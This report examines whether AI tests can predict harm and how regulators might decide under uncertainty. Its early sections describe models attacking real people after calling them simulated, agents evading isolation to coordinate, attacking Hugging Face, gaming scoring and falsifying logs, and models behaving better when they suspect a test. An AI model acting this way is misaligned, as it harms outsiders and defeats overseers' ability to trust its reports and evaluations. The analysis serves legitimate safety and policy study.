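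AISI had also been testing models for a different kind of misbehaviour. In simulations that put a model partway through an act of sabotage, Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution in interpreting these results, partly because the tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour. Even a perfect estimate of how often a model continues sabotage would not have shown how often it would deceive a stranger to finish a difficult cyber task.

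The failure rate also depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. A month earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had described four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cyber evaluations. After finding them, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million gives about one in 120 million. Neither figure is a general rate at which Claude models attack outsiders. The company's search found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of the transcripts, so in most of the others the model probably had no chance to attack anyone. AISI's runs gave the model a very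 hard task, an open connection and no filters. A regulator would need to know which of these situations a customer's use will resemble, and how often.

### What the replays added

In October, AISI researchers published a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They restarted the most serious run in a simulation, from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. During the original run, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated, and the researchers wanted to know whether better evidence would have stopped it.

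A long-running agent works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. For each version, they let the agent carry on and separately asked it direct questions about the situation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it carry on, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

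Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm. Tests that consist of asking a model what it would do, or whether an action is wrong, can therefore miss harmful behavior. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models, all from Anthropic.

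Järviniemi and colleagues then built a broader test with 100 simulated cyber challenges to see whether the July incident was a fluke. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
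| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The incident was evidently not a fluke. The two zeros at the bottom also need interpreting. When GPT-5.5 did not carry out an attack, it mostly wrote about practical obstacles in its reasoning. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have overcome them, and OpenAI's later models did have higher rates. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is much more reassuring, but the newer Anthropic models also recognised far more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour.

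### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It can make a clean record misleading, because a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs on the 100 challenges. Its successors raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the later models behave better or are just better at spotting the test.

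The latest figures are higher still. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Other evidence suggests that models act on this possibility less often than they consider it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in its behavioural audits, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 and judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of which way the choices changed, or by how much.

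In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, a related Anthropic model, cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt opened by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 did cheat on a more ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, but if the result holds up, tests with obvious temptations will make newer models look more honest than they are.

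If, in the worst case, a model suspects a test in 96 per cent of trials and always behaves well when it does, only about 40 of 1,000 clean trials would give evidence about its behaviour when it suspects nothing. The rule of three would then put the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions at about 7 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Running more trials of the same kind would be an inefficient way to lower that bound, and it would be better to make the tests harder to tell apart from real work.

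Awareness can also distort results in the other direction, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 per cent rate of attempted attacks may be higher than the rate in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such failures seriously, because Mythos 5 called real people simulated and attacked them. They found that its arguments that the people were simulated were often invalid, and the clearly invalid ones always favoured continuing the task.

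Researchers learn much of what they know about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by reading the reasoning that models write down as they work. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". If models write down less of their reasoning, or write it less faithfully, the measured rate of evaluation awareness could fall even if models recognize tests as often as before.

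### Agents that do not act independently

The other July incident arose from OpenAI's tests of its own agents. On 8 July the company set tens of thousands of them to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

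Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the benchmark. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, but believed that the scoring software would also check their methods. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Successes on a test can therefore mislead, as failures can. A correct answer from one of these agents would not have proved that it could exploit the flaw, although the group had clearly shown other dangerous abilities.

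The rule of three treats each agent as a separate trial. If 1,200 independent agents all behave well, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.25 per cent. If the same agents form 20 groups whose members always act together, the testers have 20 trials and the bound is about 14 per cent. If all 1,200 act as a single group, the testers have one trial and have learned almost nothing. The real agents were somewhere between fully independent and a single group. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

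No one could have predicted the group's conduct by testing agents one at a time, either. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by taking part in experiments to obtain information for the others. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls wrongly assuming, before starting the investigation, that a few agents had broken out separately or that several had grown from one. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved a single agent that altered the tests it had to pass or looked up the answers.

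Investigators may never know exactly what happened. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, agents had falsified parts of the record. The falsifications they found were small, but a count of failures can be wrong if the logs it is based on are inaccurate.

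### Is an incident in a test a success for testing?

AISI replies to critics that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour, so that people can deal with it before more capable models are in wide use. This reply has considerable merit. AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of its security alert, told the people affected and published an account. The model versions it tested had their filters off and were not on sale, and it knew of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The incident also led to the 100-challenge test, which other evaluators can use as a template. By the beginning of October, AISI had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and resumed most of its evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

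But AISI found the behaviour by accident. It was measuring skill at hacking, not whether an agent would deceive strangers. Staff read what the agent had been doing only after the security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. A volunteer's caution, rather than a technical barrier, kept the malicious code out, and AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases. In the OpenAI incident, the agents attacked an outside company for the sake of a benchmark score, which is a serious consequence for a test to have.

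Testing seems to have worked as exploration but failed as prediction. A regulator therefore has strong reason to require tests and act on the failures they reveal, since even one failure proves that a model is capable of the behaviour, but only weak reason to trust a model because tests found no failures. Exploration also takes time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before letting its own staff use it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while the company was monitoring that internal use.

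## Can test results be turned into a probability of harm?

Evaluators measure what a model can do, but a limit like the one for dams applies to deaths or dollars. To turn test results into an estimate of deaths or dollars, an analyst has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how much it would help them, and how much damage they would do. How much the model would help is the easiest of these to measure, because researchers can run an experiment.

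### A trial with 153 novices

On written tests, frontier models outperform experts at planning and troubleshooting biology experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that skill helps people with almost no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, each working alone, had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of the time, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

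On the main measure, four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

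Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably gave a modest benefit, and a very large one looks unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

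A regulator could not safely apply that conclusion to the models of December 2026. The participants started with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now well over a year old. They had four hours of training in how to use them, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practised users might have got more help from the same systems. But the trial also spared the novices some of the work, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

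In a separate survey, biologists and successful forecasters predicted that the trial's completion rates would be 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. At 27 per cent, about 21 people using AI would have finished, but only four did. The experts overestimated both the novices and the models, which is worrying because analysts who model AI risk rely heavily on experts' answers to such questions.

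The trial is relevant to only one factor in a risk estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the yearly risk from deliberate attacks as N × P × H, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and H the harm from a success. For biological attacks, it gives a method only for calculating P and no values for N or H.

### Building a risk model step by step

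European regulators already expect companies to attempt the whole calculation. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model large-scale risks by "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define these methods and that experts disagree on what they are. One candidate comes from nuclear engineering, where a 1975 US study broke reactor accidents into chains of events, much as dam engineers do. Reactor engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose model that people use in open-ended settings.

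One of the most detailed attempts so far is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It models nine kinds of cyberattack. The fullest published example is ransomware, in which criminals copy and encrypt a company's files and then demand money.

The analysts begin with a scenario that specifies who attacks whom and how, in this case gangs of about ten people attacking companies with 75 to 250 employees. They then split the yearly damage into four factors and estimate each one for a world without useful AI.

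| Factor | Best estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | A rough count of criminals, reduced by a series of assumed shares |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | A compromise between three calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Nine uncertain steps, each given a 50 to 90% chance, multiplied together |
| Damage per success | about $0.8 million | Industry figures on ransoms and recovery costs |

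Multiplying the four gives about $102 million a year.

The first row shows how much judgement goes into such a figure. The analysts assumed that about 700 criminal groups and individuals rent ransomware from larger suppliers, and that 200 of these are gangs of the right size. They guessed that 40 per cent of those gangs attack companies of the chosen size, that 40 per cent of these both steal and encrypt files, and that 29 per cent of the gangs that do both break in by the method in the scenario. That leaves about ten gangs, with a low estimate of one and a high estimate of 40.

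The analysts next estimate how AI changes each factor. There are no records of how often gangs succeed with and without a given model, so they link each factor to a benchmark instead. They show cybersecurity experts a benchmark task and ask what the factor's value would be if this were the hardest task the gang's AI could solve. Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and answer again separately. This structured questioning is called expert elicitation, and *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites its use by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for power plants.

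Finally, a computer combines the experts' answers by fitting a probability curve to each estimate. It then picks an expert at random, draws a random value from each of that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get a yearly total. It repeats these draws 100,000 times. The spread of the totals reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

For AI systems of October 2025, 90 per cent of the totals lay between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a roughly 200-fold range. The most common value was about $103 million. Its closeness to the original $102 million does not show that AI made no difference, because the two figures are not comparable. The earlier one is a product of best guesses, while the later one is the peak of a lopsided curve whose long upper tail pulls the average well above the peak.

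### How much weight the numbers can bear

The part of the model without AI has passed some checks. If every ransomware criminal earned about as much as the model implies, ransoms worldwide would total some $600 million a year, which is fairly close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also report a test of one of their expert reviewers. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities that they sent for review, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the probabilities were not entirely arbitrary, though the test involved only one reviewer.

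The part with AI has had no comparable test. Its published range came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five security experts. Nine human experts answered the same questions and predicted much larger increases in damage, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. Some of their answers didn't make sense. One expert gave a value one-third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure, and another gave the same estimate regardless of how hard the benchmark task was.

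Some of the links between benchmarks and crime are also weak. No suitable benchmark covered negotiating a ransom, so the analysts used a set of hacking puzzles, on the grounds that some of them involve cryptography. The analysts did not account for any improvement in companies' defences.

Murray and colleagues are right to advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The estimates for the dam varied 300-fold, but all of them were above the limit. If a regulator capped the expected damage from this kind of ransomware at $100 million a year, the cap would fall in the middle of the range, so the estimates could not establish whether the damage would exceed it.

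The model is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. The human experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, than over the chance of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. A regulator who wanted a better estimate could therefore start by collecting data on gangs and losses, which might be more informative than another benchmark.

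### Harms that nobody has listed

Ransomware has years of records, but Murray and colleagues accept that a completely new kind of attack would need a different approach. Carpenter and colleagues propose one in *Dark Speculation*. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose to keep imagining events from the last group so that somebody can estimate their likelihood and cost.

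Two teams would do this work. One would write detailed stories of catastrophes, including their causes and what might have prevented them. The other, a team of insurance underwriters, would estimate how often each kind of event might occur and how much it would cost. Officials would combine the results, and the teams would start again. Carpenter and colleagues want the teams to remain independent of each other and to study several types of risk at once.

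The mathematics is a standard insurance model. If N catastrophes happen over some period and cost Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the total loss is:

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

The number of events, N, and the loss from each are random. In the simplest version, the expected loss is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. The underwriters can't estimate either average until someone specifies the kind of event.

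The US government already runs a somewhat similar exercise. In 2024 its terrorism insurance programme asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind. Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover nearby. However, they were not asked how likely such a bomb was. The exercise therefore supports only the easier half of the proposal, which is estimating the losses from a specified disaster. Underwriters who had to estimate the frequency of an unprecedented AI disaster would have little more evidence than anyone else.

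Carpenter and colleagues expect their process to reduce both alarm and complacency, since some fears will look less plausible once a writer has to explain each step. That seems right, although a vivid story can also make an event feel more likely, even though each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. Even after a hundred stories, nobody would know how many possible catastrophes had been missed. The process would still improve on the dam formula, in which a scenario nobody has thought of counts as zero.

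### The dispute over extinction

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are the most contested. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that these figures are speculation presented with false precision, because none of the usual grounds for trusting a probability is available.

The most familiar basis for a probability is a reference class, a group of similar past events such as Knight's house fires. Human extinction has no reference class because it has never happened, and counting smaller AI disasters would not help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably yield a tiny probability, but it would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people fear.

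A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can calculate whether a known asteroid will hit the Earth because they understand orbits, but we have no accepted theory that would let us calculate what a much more capable AI would do.

That leaves expert judgement, which people can reasonably trust when the expert has a record of being right. No expert can have such a record for extinction. If it happened, nobody would be left to check the forecasts, and survival does little to show which of two low estimates was better. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.90, so the evidence will favour the first by only 1.1 to 1.

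A product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus replies, in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who turns out to be right about AI progress. This is a good argument for forecasts over a few years. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for instance, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be above 85 per cent. The risks overlap, so the estimates don't imply a chance that high, but by 2031 it should be fairly clear whether the experts were too pessimistic. Even an excellent score on those questions would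 be only indirect evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

The law professor Matthew Tokson disagrees in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), a reply for the legal publication Lawfare. He argues that policymakers have long acted on dangers they could not quantify precisely, including climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. He says most AI experts in one survey put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more. The figure is a guess, but Tokson thinks ignoring so many specialists would be reckless. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) similarly argues that risk managers often have to get rough, disputed probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice.

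Tokson also defends the estimates themselves, arguing that an extinction scenario has parts that each have some precedent. AI already exceeds human ability in narrow fields, existing systems sometimes pursue goals their makers did not intend, and humans and invasive species have wiped out many other species. An analyst can estimate the probability of each part and multiply the results.

This is the weakest part of the reply, because the precedents show that each step is possible but not how probable it is. If informed people's estimates for each of three steps range from 5 to 50 per cent, the product could be anywhere from one in 8,000 to one in eight. A regulator might reasonably respond very differently to those two figures.

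The two sides disagree less on the main question than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor give strong reasons not to enter an extinction probability into a cost-benefit calculation or test it against a legal limit. Those reasons don't show that the risk is small, because a regulator can't trust an estimate of 0.01 per cent any more than one of 10 per cent. Tokson shows that the lack of a reliable number is no reason to do nothing, but doesn't supply a reliable number or establish which rules a regulator should adopt. The historical comparisons are also limited, as Tokson partly concedes, because climate scientists have physical theory and long records, and there have been many pandemics.

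Tokson is also a little unfair to present the other side as wanting to ignore the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor open their essay by acknowledging that concrete evidence may arrive too late. They argue that governments have to set priorities and need better grounds for doing so than these percentages.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Extremely low estimates have their own problem, as became clear in a dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published a probability, but one of them, Mangano, spoke at a conference in Oxford of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ (a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one).

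Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the collider to explain why such a figure can mislead. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made an arithmetical mistake. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

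P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is. The second covers the case in which the argument is flawed. Suppose an expert claims a risk of one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. The total is:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁶

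The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the expert refined the calculation and lowered that figure to 10⁻⁴⁰, the total risk would still be about one in a million.

The formula does not show that the collider was dangerous. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and if the risk were only one in a billion even with the argument wrong, the second term would be one in a trillion. But the argument can't be used to calculate that one in a billion, because the figure applies only if the argument has failed. It has to come from general knowledge and judgement, so the second term still contains the uncertainty that the calculation seemed to remove.

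A second, independent argument for safety can greatly reduce the problem. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the second term falls to one in a billion if the other numbers stay the same. This calculation holds only if the arguments are independent. Two assurances about an AI model that both rely on its good behaviour in tests would fail together if the model had recognised that it was being tested.

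This correction matters most when the estimated risk is very low. If an expert claims that a risk is one in ten, a one in a thousand chance of error can change the total by no more than about one in a thousand. A company that claims a one in a billion risk of catastrophe needs an argument that is almost certainly right, and long arguments seldom are. Murray and colleagues note this difficulty in safety cases, the structured arguments that some AI companies have begun to write to show that a system is safe. If a safety case depends on 20 independent claims, each 99 per cent certain, there is about an 18 per cent chance that at least one is false. A regulator would do better to examine the weakest of those claims than to ask for a more precise estimate.

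## How can a regulator choose when no probability can be trusted?

A regulator who doubts every estimate of a risk still has to make a decision. Decision theorists have developed several rules for this situation. Some ignore probabilities, while others use a range of them. The rules often lead to different decisions, even when everyone accepts the same facts.

### Four rules and an invented example

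Suppose a company wants to develop a powerful new technology. The regulator can let the company proceed, let it proceed only in stages, or stop the project. The technology could turn out to be benign, hard to manage, or catastrophic. The invented payoffs below measure, in arbitrary units, how much better or worse off society would be than if the regulator stopped the project.

| Choice | Benign world | Difficult world | Catastrophic world |
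|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 20 | −1,000 |
| Proceed in stages | 70 | 40 | −60 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going in stages brings less benefit in the benign world because it takes longer. It does better in the difficult world, where the company can fix early problems before they spread, and it limits the damage in the catastrophic one.

The expected value of a choice is its average payoff, with each world weighted by its probability. If the probabilities are 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01, then:

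proceed: (0.79 × 100) + (0.20 × 20) − (0.01 × 1,000) = 73

stages: (0.79 × 70) + (0.20 × 40) − (0.01 × 60) = 62.7

stop: 0

A regulator who maximises expected value would therefore let the company proceed, despite a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe.

Maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, needs no probabilities. The regulator finds the worst result of each choice and picks the choice whose worst result is least bad. The worst results here are −1,000, −60 and 0, so the regulator stops the project. The decision would be the same if the benign world were worth a million, because maximin depends only on the worst case for each choice.

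Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, compares each choice with the best one available in the same world. The shortfall is that choice's regret. In the benign world, for example, the best choice is worth 100, so stopping has a regret of 100 and going in stages has a regret of 30.

| Choice | Benign | Difficult | Catastrophic | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
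| Proceed in stages | 30 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Stop | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

The regulator chooses to proceed in stages because that option has the smallest maximum regret, so three respectable rules have now led to three different choices.

Robust decision making is a procedure that Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts start with a few candidate policies and run each through a computer model many times, under very different assumptions about the future. They look for the conditions in which a policy fails, change the policy to cope with them, and run the model again.

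*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study of climate policy that worked this way. The study compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for cleaner technology, and the two together in 1,611 simulated futures. The combination was preferable if severe climate damage and departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. People who disagreed about the exact odds could therefore still agree on the policy.

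Lempert and his co-authors define a robust strategy as "one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". By that definition, going in stages is the robust choice in the invented table. The test holds the probability of the difficult world at 0.20, varies the chance of catastrophe from zero to 80 per cent, and counts regret as small when a choice's expected value is within 20 units of the best. Going in stages passes at every chance of catastrophe up to about 65 per cent, whereas proceeding passes only below about 4 per cent and stopping only above about 34 per cent.

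Mogensen and Thorstad worry that this way of reasoning implicitly relies on probabilities. Measuring how much of the range a policy covers gives equal weight to probabilities from 40 to 50 per cent and those from zero to 10. A regulator who is confident that the chance is below 1 per cent has no reason to care how a policy would do at 50 per cent. Mogensen and Thorstad think this worry may have an answer. They also note that the method's developers give no rule for deciding which regrets count as small. With a limit of 10 units instead of 20, going in stages would no longer pass if the chance of catastrophe were below about 1 per cent.

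### Which side of the break-even point?

Some philosophers and economists would tell the regulator to make a best guess at the probabilities and maximise expected value anyway. Milton Friedman went further and rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. In *‘We simply do not know’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies that a person's choices can imply probabilities, as his two Labradors' choices do, but that this gives no one a reason to trust those probabilities.

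The table shows the danger of relying on a best guess. A regulator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent lets the company proceed and expects a gain of 73. If the true chance is 10 per cent, proceeding has an expected loss of 26, while going in stages would have had an expected gain of 51.

Often the regulator can avoid guessing by working backwards from the decision. Let q be the chance of catastrophe, and again hold the difficult world at 0.20, so that the chance of the benign world is 0.80 − q. The expected values are then:

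proceed: 84 − 1,100q

stages: 64 − 130q

stop: 0

Proceeding and going in stages have the same expected value when 970q = 20, or when q is about 2.1 per cent. Going in stages is the best option from there until q reaches about 49 per cent, above which stopping is better. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and another at 40, the regulator doesn't have to settle the argument, because going in stages is best in either case. If the experts say 0.5 and 5 per cent, the regulator needs to know who is closer to the truth. A regulator may only need to find out which side of a break-even point the risk lies on, which is much easier than finding out how large the risk is.

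*‘We simply do not know’* gives a similar example in dollars. If a rule would cost $100 million and its benefits would be somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency should adopt it, even if nobody can say which part of the range is most likely. The method can't settle the decision when the range includes the break-even point, as it does when a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from nothing to $900 billion.

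An agency in that position might treat all the possibilities as equally likely, a rule called the principle of insufficient reason. In the invented table, giving each world a one in three chance makes the expected value of going in stages about 17 units and that of proceeding about −293. Sunstein calls the rule essentially arbitrary, because an agency that knows nothing about the probabilities has no more reason to think them equal than unequal. The answer also depends on how the analyst divides up the worlds, since splitting the benign world into two versions would raise its total weight from a third to a half.

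The break-even points depend just as heavily on the payoffs. If an unrestrained catastrophe caused a loss of 10,000 units instead of 1,000, going in stages would become better than proceeding at a chance of catastrophe of about 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the earlier figure. If going in stages limited the loss to 600 units instead of 60, it would be better than stopping only while the chance of catastrophe was below 10 per cent, and the minimax regret rule would favour stopping. So people who agree about the probability of catastrophe can still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about how much a staged approach would limit the damage, which may be easier to study than the probability. None of the four rules accounts for a catastrophe that nobody has included in the table.

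### When does it make sense to plan for the worst?

Maximin appeals to a regulator facing a possible catastrophe with no known probability. The philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances, in which the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst result of the other choices.

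The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the idea with two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or are shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, almost everyone would take the second gamble, because an extra $50 isn't worth the possibility of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic and argues that climate change meets all the conditions.

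Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would pay any price to avoid a one in a million chance of disaster. Sunstein thinks this misses the point, because Rawls recommended the rule for people who don't know the odds. The objection is stronger when the regulator knows the range in which the probability lies. If the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent, following maximin could mean paying an enormous price to remove a small risk.

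A more practical difficulty is that Rawls's conditions make the choice too easy. A regulator hardly needs a theory to adopt a precaution that costs almost nothing and prevents a catastrophe, but real precautions are usually expensive. Sunstein notes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing very large gains in money, health and safety. Costs also add up when there are many dangers. An agency facing 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend its whole budget on the first few and have nothing left for a very bad but not catastrophic hazard with a 90 per cent chance of happening. The examples philosophers chose also give reason for caution. Gardiner included genetically modified crops, and Jon Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power in 1983, but Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date.

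In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he advises regulators to ask how much worse one worst case is than the other, and what they would give up to avoid it. This is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It requires some idea of how large the gains and losses are, not just how they rank.

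Applying these questions to the invented table separates two decisions that maximin treats as one. Moving from full speed to stages improves the worst case by 940 units and lowers the outcome in the benign world by 30. Moving from stages to a complete stop improves the worst case by another 60, but lowers the outcome by 70 in the benign world and 40 in the difficult one. The case for the first move is far stronger, and a regulator can see this without knowing the chance of catastrophe.

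### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a legal answer to uncertain dangers. It appears in at least 14 international documents, and the European Union's treaty makes it a basis of environmental policy. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) shows that its meaning varies widely. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which came from a meeting of scientists, officials and activists, is a stronger version. It calls for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established the cause, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Some versions would prohibit an activity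 until its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk.

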